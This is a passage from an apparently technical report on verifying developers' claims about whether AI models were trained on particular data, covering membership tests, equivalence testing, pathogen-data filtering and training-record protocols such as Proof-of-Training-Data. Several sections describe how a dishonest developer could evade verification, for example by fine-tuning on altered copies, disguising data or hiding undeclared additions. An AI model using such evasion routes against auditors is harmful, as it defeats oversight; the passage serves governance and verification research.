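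The publisher can partly make up for this by testing many articles. If the model had memorised 0.6% of the passages in the licensed corpus, the same share as in Books3, a verifier who tested one random passage from each of 1,000 articles would find about six memorised passages. The chance of finding none would be 0.2%. The share for news could be much lower, which would require a larger sample. The verifier should run the same probe on the articles held back from training, because stock phrases and agency copy would produce matches there too. A few long matches in the licensed articles and none in an equally large held-back sample would support the developer's inclusion claim.

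### Text that the model completes without having trained on it

The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that a model can also complete a passage that its developer deleted from the training data. The researchers checked a random selection of these passages and found near-copies of every one in the original training data. They found no sign that models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had come up with a complex passage independently. A long, unpredictable match is therefore still good evidence that the model trained on the text in some form.

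Liu and colleagues also produced this effect on purpose. They took three texts too recent to be in the training data of Google's Gemma 2 models, each about 1,000 characters long, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the altered versions alone. When they replaced half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time, even the smallest model learned to complete the original word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters often worked too. Training on 25-token fragments surrounded by random text mostly failed. Larger models generally did better, so the method would probably be easier to use on a frontier model.

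A developer could use this to get around a search for the restricted biology papers. The search would find no long run of matching tokens in the training data, even though the model could reproduce the papers. The probe would correctly show that the model had learned them.

A developer could also cheat in the other direction by fine-tuning a model on a few hundred of the publisher's articles until it could reproduce them, then presenting those articles as evidence of training on all two million. To prevent this, the verifier should choose the test passages at random, and only after the developer has committed to the final weights.

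## Showing that a dataset was not used

A developer that denies training on the restricted biology dataset might offer a negative test result as evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect the data if the developer had used it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that two studies can nearly always agree in finding no effect if both are small enough. Similarly, a developer allowed to choose its own test could pass by choosing a weak one.

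### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose the verifier starts out thinking it equally likely that the developer did or did not use the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a negative result:

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{P(\text{used})\,(1-\text{TPR})}{P(\text{used})\,(1-\text{TPR}) + P(\text{not used})\,(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

The table applies this to three tests. The first test's error rates are those of the log-likelihood ratio on single documents in the coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 1B.

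| TPR | FPR | Probability of use after a negative result | Probability of use after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 1% | 49.3% | 79.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 17.4% | 94.1% |
| 99% | 5% | 1.0% | 95.2% |

A negative result from the first test gives the verifier almost no information, because the test is negative for 96.2% of used documents and 99% of unused ones. A positive result is fairly informative. Raising the power from 80% to 99% hardly changes what a positive result means, but it lowers the probability of use after a negative result from 17% to 1%. An inclusion claim therefore depends mostly on a low false-positive rate, and an exclusion claim on high power.

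The verifier's conclusion also depends on their starting belief. A verifier who is 90% sure that the developer used the data would still put the probability at 65% if the developer passed the second test, and at 9% if it passed the third.

### Why negative claims carry a heavier burden

Arms inspectors have long had the same difficulty. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it. For nuclear weapons, the established way is to detonate one. To show that it lacks a capability, a state may need to supply a lot of varied evidence. It can credibly account for one team of scientists' work, but it can hardly show that no other team exists.

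Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope. Inspectors start from what the state has declared, because a declaration contains a limited number of concrete claims. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, which both exposes and discourages cheating. Finally, they work out how much of an input with a known total, such as computing power, went to the declared activities, since only the remainder could have gone to hidden ones.

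For training data, the first method means searching the files that the developer says it used. Statistical tests are an example of the second, since they can reveal data missing from the declaration. The third, accounting for computing power, would help detect large undeclared training runs but not the use of the biology dataset. If its 100,000 papers average 10,000 tokens each, they total a billion tokens, or 0.01% of a ten-trillion-token training run, which is probably too small a share for any such accounting to detect.

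How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation could do. According to Harack and colleagues, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

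### Making use the null hypothesis

A test can support an exclusion claim if its null hypothesis is that the developer *did* use the data. The null has to specify a minimum amount, because no statistical test can distinguish using one paper among 100,000 from using none. The verifier has to choose the smallest use that matters, such as a tenth of the papers, so that the null is that the developer used at least that much. Rejecting it supports the claim that the developer used less.

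Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate it with the heart rates of two small groups, which differ with a p-value of 0.28. Many papers would report this as "no difference", but if a difference of three beats per minute would matter, the result is inconclusive because the data cannot rule out a difference that large. A similar comparison with many more measurements does rule it out. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a large positive difference and one against a large negative one. An exclusion claim needs only the first, since training on a paper normally raises the probability the model gives it.

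Veterinary surveys use a reversed null as well. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan to show that an island in Timor-Leste was free of African swine fever. The null hypothesis was that at least 10% of the population of 5,000 was infected. The test detects 98% of infections, so the chance that 29 random samples would all be negative under that null is

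$$(1 - 0.10 \times 0.98)^{29} \approx 0.05.$$

Twenty-nine negative samples would rule out an infection rate of 10% or more, but not a rate of 1%. Absolute proof that no animal is infected would require a perfect test on every animal, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains.

A verifier cannot simply copy this method, because a test on a single document detects far fewer members and also raises false alarms. Health officials can investigate each positive result, so *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, which models polio surveillance in Nigeria, assumes no false positives. A verifier has no second test to confirm that a flagged paper was used. If the developer had used a tenth of the papers, the test with a TPR of 3.8% would flag 1.28% of them, compared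 with 1% if the developer had used none. The verifier would need about 9,000 papers to tell those rates apart, but far fewer if it averaged the scores instead.

#### An exclusion test step by step

1. The prover and the verifier agree on the smallest use that matters. They do this before anyone computes a score, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends. In this example it is a tenth of the papers, each used once.
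2. The verifier demonstrates the test's power on papers that the developer certainly used. It picks them at random from the declared training data and compares them with similar unused papers. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference was 0.0221 nats per token.
3. The verifier compares the disputed papers with similar unused ones, and calculates the average difference and its upper 95% confidence limit.
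4. It rejects the null hypothesis if that limit is below a tenth of the effect from step 2, here about 0.0022.

If the differences vary as much as they did in that experiment, the limit for 1,200 pairs is about 0.0015 above the measured average. An average of 0.0003 would give a limit of 0.0018, so the verifier could conclude that the developer used less than about 8% of the papers. Thirteen pairs are enough to detect use of the whole collection 80% of the time, but they put the limit about 0.014 above the average. Even an average of zero would only rule out the use of more than about two thirds of the collection.

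The two error rates also swap meanings. The 5% is now the chance of clearing a developer that used a tenth of the papers, and 80% power means the test fails to clear one truthful developer in five. Clearing 99% of truthful developers would take about 3,100 pairs. A developer the test does not clear may still be telling the truth, so the verifier should report the case as unresolved unless the ordinary test also finds evidence of use.

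Step 2 matters most, and it is easy to get wrong. If the known papers appeared several times in the training data, or only near its end, they will be easier to detect than disputed papers that appeared once at the start, and the test will seem more powerful than it is.

Papers known to be in the training data can also help estimate how much of the collection the developer used. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an estimate that can be written as

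$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\mu}_{\text{test}} - \hat{\mu}_0}{\hat{\mu}_1 - \hat{\mu}_0},$$

where the three averages are the scores of the disputed, unused and used documents. If unused papers average 0.042, used ones 0.065 and the disputed ones 0.0443, the estimated share is 10%.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate the share of a dataset that was used to train an image generator, using synthetic images as the unused group. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average error was 5.8 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would be hard to tell from zero. They left out the case in which the developer used none of the images because, they say, other methods already answer that question. Their results therefore do not show what the method would estimate when a developer truthfully says it did not use a dataset.

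### When the developer used only part of the data

When an exclusion claim is false, the most common reason is probably that the developer used part of the dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers find it hard to filter very large datasets, partly because filters make mistakes. A developer that tried in good faith to remove the biology papers could easily have missed some.

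If the developer used only a tenth of a collection, the average effect falls tenfold while the variation between documents stays about the same. The test then needs about a hundred times as many pairs, according to the sample-size formula for pooled tests. The table shows the number of pairs needed for 80% power at a 5% error rate, based on the OLMo 2 experiment.

| Share of the collection used | With a nearly ideal reference model | With the checkpoint from before mid-training |
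|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 87 |
| Half | about 50 | about 350 |
| A tenth | about 1,200 | about 8,700 |
| A hundredth | about 120,000 | about 870,000 |

The last row describes the careless web crawl that collected 1,000 of the 100,000 biology papers. Even with a nearly ideal reference model and a matching unused paper for every disputed one, the verifier would have too few papers to rule out such a crawl by comparing averages.

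Small differences between the disputed papers and the comparison papers also matter more. Training on a tenth of the disputed papers would raise their average gain by only 0.0022 nats per token, far less than the 0.0421 that unused arXiv papers gained in the OLMo 2 experiment. If the comparison papers had gained 0.002 more from related text than the disputed ones, that difference would hide nearly all of the effect. For new data, a government could avoid the problem by withholding a random sample of documents, even from approved laboratories, and using it for comparison.

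A test designed for whole collections can miss partial use, even when a model has trained on most of a collection. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) fine-tuned models on random parts of several datasets. When the models had trained on 75% of a dataset, the test missed one model on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed models on every dataset. Planted markers also help detect partial use. With their synonym markers, German and colleagues could still detect use when a model had trained on only 35% of the marked texts, by comparing 50 marked texts with 50 unused ones.

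### Indirect use and faint traces

An exclusion test covers only the kinds of use that its known papers represent. Suppose the known papers come from a late stage of training, but the disputed papers appeared once near the start and left a trace one fifth as strong. The verifier would then need 25 times as many pairs, about 30,000 instead of 1,200. In the OLMo 2 experiment, testing a paper in a different file format left only about 35% of the trace, which would raise the number of pairs needed about eightfold.

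Paraphrases are harder still. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned models on reworded versions of their training texts. Membership tests that worked on the original wording became much weaker, although the meaning had not changed. A negative result from the test that Liu and colleagues ran on reworded news stories, with its 10% detection rate and nominal 5% false-positive rate, would lower a 50% belief only to 48.6%. (Heavier fine-tuning on paraphrases did leave a clearer trace.)

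The same weakness applies to synthetic data derived from the papers. A developer could have one model write summaries of the papers and exam questions about them, then train another model only on that output.

Developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to recite its training data will expose the student to that data. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students memorised some of the private text that their teacher had memorised. A developer that uses another company's model as a teacher may not know what that model was trained on, so it could sincerely deny using the biology papers when its own model had learned from them through the teacher.

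Some forms of distillation leave a trace that a test on the original text is likely to miss. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives each next token. Only the teacher has access to private records. The student's loss on fixed reference answers often gave little sign of which records the teacher had used. Lu and colleagues found more evidence by sampling new answers from the student and comparing their probabilities with those from reference models.

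A developer acting in bad faith could also weaken the trace deliberately.

An exclusion claim should therefore state which forms of use it rules out. A developer might deny only training on the files themselves, or might also deny training on text derived from them or on the outputs of a model that used them. A test on the original wording is much better suited to the narrower claim.

### Restricted pathogen data

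The government in the biology example has real counterparts. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could help an AI model design dangerous pathogens. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 contains genetic sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Level 2 adds data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers variants with those traits enhanced, from virus families that could cause human pandemics.

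The proposal applies to new data before developers can get it, so an owner could plant markers and set aside comparison documents. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using hidden watermarks and adding decoys, which are realistic but fake records containing subtle biological impossibilities. They intend the decoys mainly to reveal improper access, but a verifier could probably also use them as canaries if the owner kept similar decoys unreleased for comparison.

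One method of watermarking genetic data replaces some codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code, with others that produce the same protein. The mark exists only in the genetic sequence, not in the resulting protein sequence, so a negative watermark test on a model trained on the protein sequences would not show whether the developer had used the data. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping watermarks intact when someone edits the data is still difficult.

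Viral sequences also have many near-copies. A restricted variant may differ from a public strain at only a few positions, so a model trained on the public strain would predict most of the restricted one. An exclusion test that used less closely related viruses for comparison would often fail to clear truthful developers.

For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would rely less on testing afterwards. Approved researchers would run their programs on the data in a secure computing environment, from which they could not remove the weights of models trained there.

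### Testing for the knowledge instead

The government ultimately cares about the information a model can give about dangerous pathogens, and a verifier can test that directly by asking the model questions. Such a test may detect indirect use, since a model that learned a method from a summary may answer as well as one trained on the paper. But it cannot show where the model learned the information. The model could have learned the same facts from a textbook, so a high score would not contradict the developer's claim not to have used the dataset.

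O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing a subject from the training data leaves a model ignorant of it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed the documents, about 8% of the total, that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. On one version of a benchmark about such threats, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their unrelated abilities did not appear to suffer.

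A verifier who used the original WMDP-Bio benchmark could mistake test-taking tricks for forbidden knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately.

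A reversed null works here too. If a model gets 25% of those 1,076 questions right, the upper 95% limit on its true score is about 27%. Assuming that it picks at random when it lacks the knowledge to answer, the verifier can rule out that it has the knowledge to answer more than about 3% of the questions. This limit is much tighter than most membership tests could provide, but it applies to the model's knowledge of the subject and doesn't show whether any particular paper was used.

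A low score could also mean that the developer trained on the subject and later suppressed the model's answers. Further training can help distinguish these cases. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text. After they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. A verifier could run the same check on a copy of the weights inside an enclave without bringing in any dangerous material. The check might not expose other methods of suppression.

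#### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran similar experiments on models that predict protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. An equivalence test showed that filtering changed the loss on other proteins by less than 0.02 nats. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering had a larger effect on larger language models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

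When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on the families they had removed. Poor performance on one family is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer left that family out, if the verifier knows how well a similar unfiltered model would do. The result also supports an assumption behind the Biosecurity Data Levels, that data mainly enables closely related abilities.

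However, the power of such a test varies widely between viruses. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between the largest model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements by 0.342 for retroviruses, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. This test could therefore hardly show whether a developer had excluded influenza data.

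These studies removed whole subjects, which makes a model's ignorance easier to detect. The developer in the biology example excluded one dataset and may have kept thousands of other microbiology papers, so its model would probably do well on general questions about pathogens. The verifier would need questions about findings that appear only in the restricted papers, and would have to keep those questions secret.

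#### How much data is enough to matter

Filtering experiments can also help a verifier decide how much use of a dataset is enough to matter. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data substantially resisted relearning the subject when fine-tuned on up to 305 million tokens about it. If the biology papers average 10,000 tokens, the 1,000 papers from the careless crawl would contain only 10 million tokens. They would probably add little to a language model's general knowledge of the subject, although a single paper could still contain the one method the government most wants to restrict.

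Protein models relearn much faster. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model with 650 million parameters on the excluded data, it matched the unfiltered one on influenza A and other human-infecting viruses within about 130 million tokens. Even for the largest model, recovering the lost performance on viral proteins cost less than $80 of compute. An exclusion test for such a model may therefore have to rule out training on even very small amounts of data.

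Excluding data from training also does not stop a model from using it when it appears in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Even if a developer truthfully says it excluded the restricted papers, and its model passes every test for them, the model could still help someone who already has a copy.

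## Using the developer's training records

A developer's records of a training run normally include the documents, their order, the code, and intermediate checkpoints. If the developer commits to these records and lets a test use them, the verifier no longer has to rely on the faint traces that documents leave in the finished model.

The developer's exclusion claim about the biology dataset then holds if the declared data contains none of the restricted papers and the developer trained only on that data. A program can check the first condition by searching the declared data. Checking the second requires showing that the declared data produced the model.

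### Searching the declared data

The verifier has the restricted papers, so a program can split each one into short runs of words and search for them in the declared data. This works far better than a statistical test when papers got in by accident. In the careless crawl example, a search that found only half of the 1,000 papers would still return 500. A person could then read some of these to check that they are real copies, and one confirmed copy is enough to contradict the claim.

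A search for matching words misses translations, summaries and thorough paraphrases. Looser matching finds more of the near-copies but also returns more irrelevant documents.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a working example of a search by an outsider who could not see the data. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops privacy software. Its partner was EleutherAI, the research group that released the Pythia models and, for this project, hosted a private collection of over 200,000 documents. The evaluator looked for three common biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous ones:

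1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. They wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and ran it on the real data.
4. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents that the search flagged and gave the evaluator only a summary.

The program scored documents by how often each search term appeared in them, giving more weight to terms that were rare in other documents. In the table, recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

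| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search did best on "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. Many of the documents it missed were about products and reagents. Low precision is less of a problem here than in a membership test, because someone can open a flagged document and see what it is.

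The project's evaluator could not measure recall on hidden data, so OpenMined recommends measuring a search's performance independently beforehand. A verifier searching for the restricted papers could do this by mixing copies, excerpts and paraphrases of some of them into ordinary text and counting how many the program finds. The project also did not resolve how an evaluator can be sure that the developer ran the program on the promised data. EleutherAI had no reason to cheat, so this problem matters more in a dispute, where the developer might have one.

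#### Disguised data

A dishonest developer could declare the restricted papers in a disguised form that a search would not recognise. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues propose *data validation*, which checks whether the declared data looks like what the developer says it is. They describe four methods:

- *Frequency analysis* compares statistics such as how often each token appears with what is normal for that kind of text.
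- *Data tracing* asks the developer to show where a random sample of the data came from, for example by giving its position in a public dataset or the program that generated it.
- A model trained on ordinary data can measure how predictable the declared data is. Disguised text should be unusually hard to predict.
- A capable AI model can read the data and report anything suspicious.

The last method could also find paraphrases and translations, and it need not take much computation. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters could process all the data with about 0.3% of the computation used for training.

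None of these methods is reliable by itself. Unusual data may be legitimate, especially as developers use more synthetic text, and someone may have tampered with a public dataset before the developer used it. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the records securely so that verifiers can re-examine them when better methods exist. A developer might then hesitate to cheat even if it could fool today's checks.

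### Checking that the declared data produced the model

A clean search result is worthless if the developer left the restricted papers out of its declaration. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call the remaining problem *Proof-of-Training-Data*: convincing a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. Their protocol avoids repeating the whole run. It applies cheap checks to the whole record and repeats only small parts of the training:

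1. Before training, the developer computes a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of every document and combines them into a single random seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
2. The developer trains in that order and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The documents between two checkpoints form a *segment*.
3. The verifier checks that the last checkpoint matches the model in question, and that the hashes really give the declared starting weights and order.
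4. At each checkpoint, the verifier tests whether the model has just trained on the documents in the declared segment.
5. The verifier looks for unusual jumps in the weights or in the loss on held-out text.
6. The verifier repeats the training for any suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

#### The committed seed

For documents $d_1$ to $d_a$, the seed is

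$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\circ$ joins its outputs together, and $r$ is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data.

Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed, and so different starting weights and a different document order. The developer therefore has to fix the documents before it knows the starting weights or the order. This prevents it from working backwards from a finished model, either by choosing starting weights close to the final ones or by designing documents that push the weights in a chosen direction.

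#### The test for recent data

This test relies on forgetting, which makes a document's trace strongest just after training. Choi and colleagues measure the trace by comparing the document's loss with the average loss on a validation set:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average validation loss under } W - L(d, W),$$

where $W$ is a checkpoint. They then calculate how much $M$ rises from one checkpoint to the next. For documents in the segment between those checkpoints, the rise should be larger than for other documents.

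To check the order, the verifier samples documents from the declared segment and counts how many have a larger rise than the median for all the training data. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed the median. With 100 documents, 60 or more would exceed it by chance only 2.8% of the time. The verifier can also combine the counts from all the checkpoints.

A similar comparison gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. By definition, 10% of the validation documents are in the bottom tenth for this rise. If the developer skipped a share $\kappa$ of a segment, at least about $10\% \times \kappa$ of the segment's documents should fall in that range too. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about 10% of the segment.

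This comparison is useful for testing the claim that the training data included the licensed corpus, because the verifier can test each article at the checkpoint just after the model trained on it, before later training weakens its effect on the model.

### What the protocol caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The trace of recent data was clearer in larger models. It became fainter near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but was still clear in the largest Pythia model.

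The table lists the false records they tried and the evidence that exposed them:

| False record | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two different runs joined together | A large jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier segments after it |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No sign of recent training on the declared segments |
| Declared data that the developer had skipped | Too many documents with a small rise, even when only 5% were missing |
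| Undeclared data added to a segment | A larger change in the weights than in other segments, and different weights after retraining |

The new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining of segments. They use four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data.

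Choi and colleagues present these checks as a first proposal and do not prove that they would stop every attack. Baker and colleagues add that the developer could also falsify the training code, so the verifier has to check that the code carries out ordinary training. They list further checks, such as whether the model improved at the rate expected for its size and data.

#### The smallest addition it could miss

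Undeclared additions are the biggest weakness, and they matter most for an exclusion claim. The test for recent data can't detect them if the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. In the GPT-2 experiment, it detected nothing even when Choi and colleagues enlarged a segment by 50%.

The other checks detected much smaller additions. The smallest that Choi and colleagues tried on GPT-2 was 5% of one segment, about 25 million tokens of computer code added to web text. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, they added a thirty-second of a segment, about 65 million tokens of the same kind of text as the rest. Retraining the segment revealed the addition in both cases. They did not test how small an addition retraining could detect, but they acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations.

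A verifier could miss the biology dataset because it is so small. A ten-trillion-token run split into 144 segments would have about 69 billion tokens in each. The 100,000 papers total about a billion tokens, so putting them all in one segment would add only 1.4% to it, less than half the smallest share tested. The resulting change in the weights might be too small to notice, and a verifier who retrained five segments at random would have only a 3.5% chance of including the one with the papers. If the developer spread the papers evenly over the run, they would make up only 0.01% of each segment, and hardware noise might hide their effect.

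A verifier who has the restricted papers can do better than this, because they know which documents to test. They could measure the model's loss on the papers at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop that does not appear for comparable unused papers. At that point the model would have had less time to forget the papers than the finished model has, so the test would probably need fewer of them. The verifier would have to correct for the number of checkpoints examined, and could still miss papers that the developer had reworded.

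### Recording every update

A more detailed record leaves less room for undeclared data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) make a signed entry for every weight update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and of the documents in the batch. A program then replays a random 1% of the updates and checks that the results match the record.

The chance of replaying at least one update that includes undeclared data is about 10% if there are ten such updates and 95% if there are 300. If each update uses ten million tokens, the developer could fit the biology papers into as few as 100 updates and would have a 63% chance of being caught. Spreading them over more updates would increase that chance, as long as the replay is exact enough to reveal a few extra documents, but it would help the developer evade a test that averages over the finished model.

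In experiments on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method almost always detected additions large enough to corrupt a model's behaviour. Liu and Sharma found that the 2023 statistical test could not detect additions reliably. For their 2-billion-parameter model, keeping the record made training take at most 19% longer and use 11% more memory. A verifier can also check whether any passage is in the record, but the check compares fingerprints, so it would miss a paraphrase.

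The practical version runs an obfuscated program on the developer's own machines and assumes the developer can't tamper with it. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the reliance on that assumption. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol for proving that each batch came from a dataset the developer committed to, though it covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small part of the model.

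*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for full-scale pretraining. The developer would commit to the data, architecture and starting weights before the run. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, and the developer would have to prove that randomly chosen steps match both the commitments and the traffic. The paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the hardware give exactly repeatable results. Nobody has built the system yet, and the paper estimates that a proof of concept would take about three years.

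Network recordings would give the verifier evidence that did not come from the developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could also provide such evidence by occasionally saving a signed snapshot of their memory. The declared training run would have to be consistent with these snapshots.

### Comparison documents from the training order

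Training records can also improve the statistical tests. Most of those tests need unused documents that match the training documents. If the training order is random, the documents scheduled after each checkpoint meet this need, as CheckMIABench showed with Pythia.

For the licensed corpus, the verifier could compare articles used in training before a checkpoint with articles scheduled for after it. This tests only the checkpoint, because the finished model trained on both groups. The validation set in Proof-of-Training-Data can also test the finished model, because the developer leaves those documents out of the whole run. They are the last documents in a random order that depends on the hashes of all the documents, so the developer can't choose which ones to leave out.

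The verifier can use the same documents to measure the power of an exclusion test. The records show when and how often the developer used each known paper, so the verifier can choose papers that match the kind of use it wants to rule out, such as a single copy early in training. The verifier still has to find unused papers that match the restricted ones, because the declared data may contain nothing similar.

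Random ordering has limits too. If the developer trains in stages, the comparison is valid only within a stage whose data it shuffled. Near-copies of the same text can also fall on both sides of the checkpoint.

### Linking a model to a training run

A developer could hand over an honest record of the wrong model. A random training order allows the verifier to check for this without any unused documents. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, start from the fact that models remember recent documents better than old ones. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the earlier writing remain.) Their test has three steps:

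1. Take a random sample of documents from the record and note when the run used each one.
2. Measure the log-likelihood that the model in question gives to each document.
3. Calculate the rank correlation $\rho$ between the log-likelihoods and the positions in the training order.

If the model did not come from that run, the random order has nothing to do with how well it predicts the documents, and $\rho$ should be close to zero. The p-value for $n$ documents comes from

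$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

which follows a known distribution under the null hypothesis. The objection by Zhang and colleagues does not apply, because the false-positive rate depends only on the shuffle.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the sample can be very large. With a $\rho$ of 0.01, 100,000 documents give a p-value of about 0.0008, and a million give one below $10^{-22}$. Subtracting the log-likelihoods of an unrelated reference model reduced the number of tokens needed about tenfold.

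Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six. They also found a false training data claim, apparently an honest mistake. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its log-likelihoods followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

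The developer doesn't have to reveal its whole dataset for this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. But the test cannot show that the record is complete, because a model can still pass after further training. The test linked an OLMo model to its first run through the data even after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training. A developer could therefore train further on the biology papers and leave that out of the record without failing the test.

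### Retraining a stage without the disputed data

The records also let the developer build a reference model like the twin in the OLMo 2 experiment. The developer would start from the last checkpoint before the licensed articles appeared and repeat the rest of the stage without them, using the same code and data order.

The cost depends mainly on how early in training the articles appeared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, repeating the last 1% of training would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million. Repeating the last 10% would cost ten times as much, and if the articles were spread throughout training, the whole run would have to be repeated. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, even the last 1% would cost $10 million.

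Repeating a late stage of training is not unusual. AI2 published three versions of the last stage of pretraining for both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. A developer that expects to need to prove it used a licensed corpus could save the articles for such a stage. The reference would then take less compute to produce, and the articles would leave a stronger trace.

For an exclusion claim, retraining instead checks whether the training record is accurate. If the developer is telling the truth, its declared data contains no biology papers to remove, so repeating a training stage should reproduce the original model apart from hardware noise. A larger difference would suggest undeclared data or some other error in the record. The verifier could then check whether the original model predicts the restricted papers better than the retrained one does. Related papers in the declared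 data could not explain a difference, since both models trained on them. But if the developer had used the restricted papers before the repeated stage began, both models would have learned from them, and the comparison could not detect that earlier use.

### Data generated during reinforcement learning

Most of these methods assume the training data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers as it goes, so the developer cannot commit to them or shuffle them in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. They describe a partial solution for data that arrives in batches, in which the developer commits to each batch and computes a new seed before training on it. The batches must be too large for the developer to try every possible order. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also check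 how the developer generated the data.

The problems that the model practises on usually exist before training, so a test can look for them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compare the finished model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. They have both models answer a problem several times, then measure how much the success rate and the probabilities of the answers have changed. The AUC was about 0.8 for mathematics problems and about 0.7 for tasks such as following instructions or using tools.

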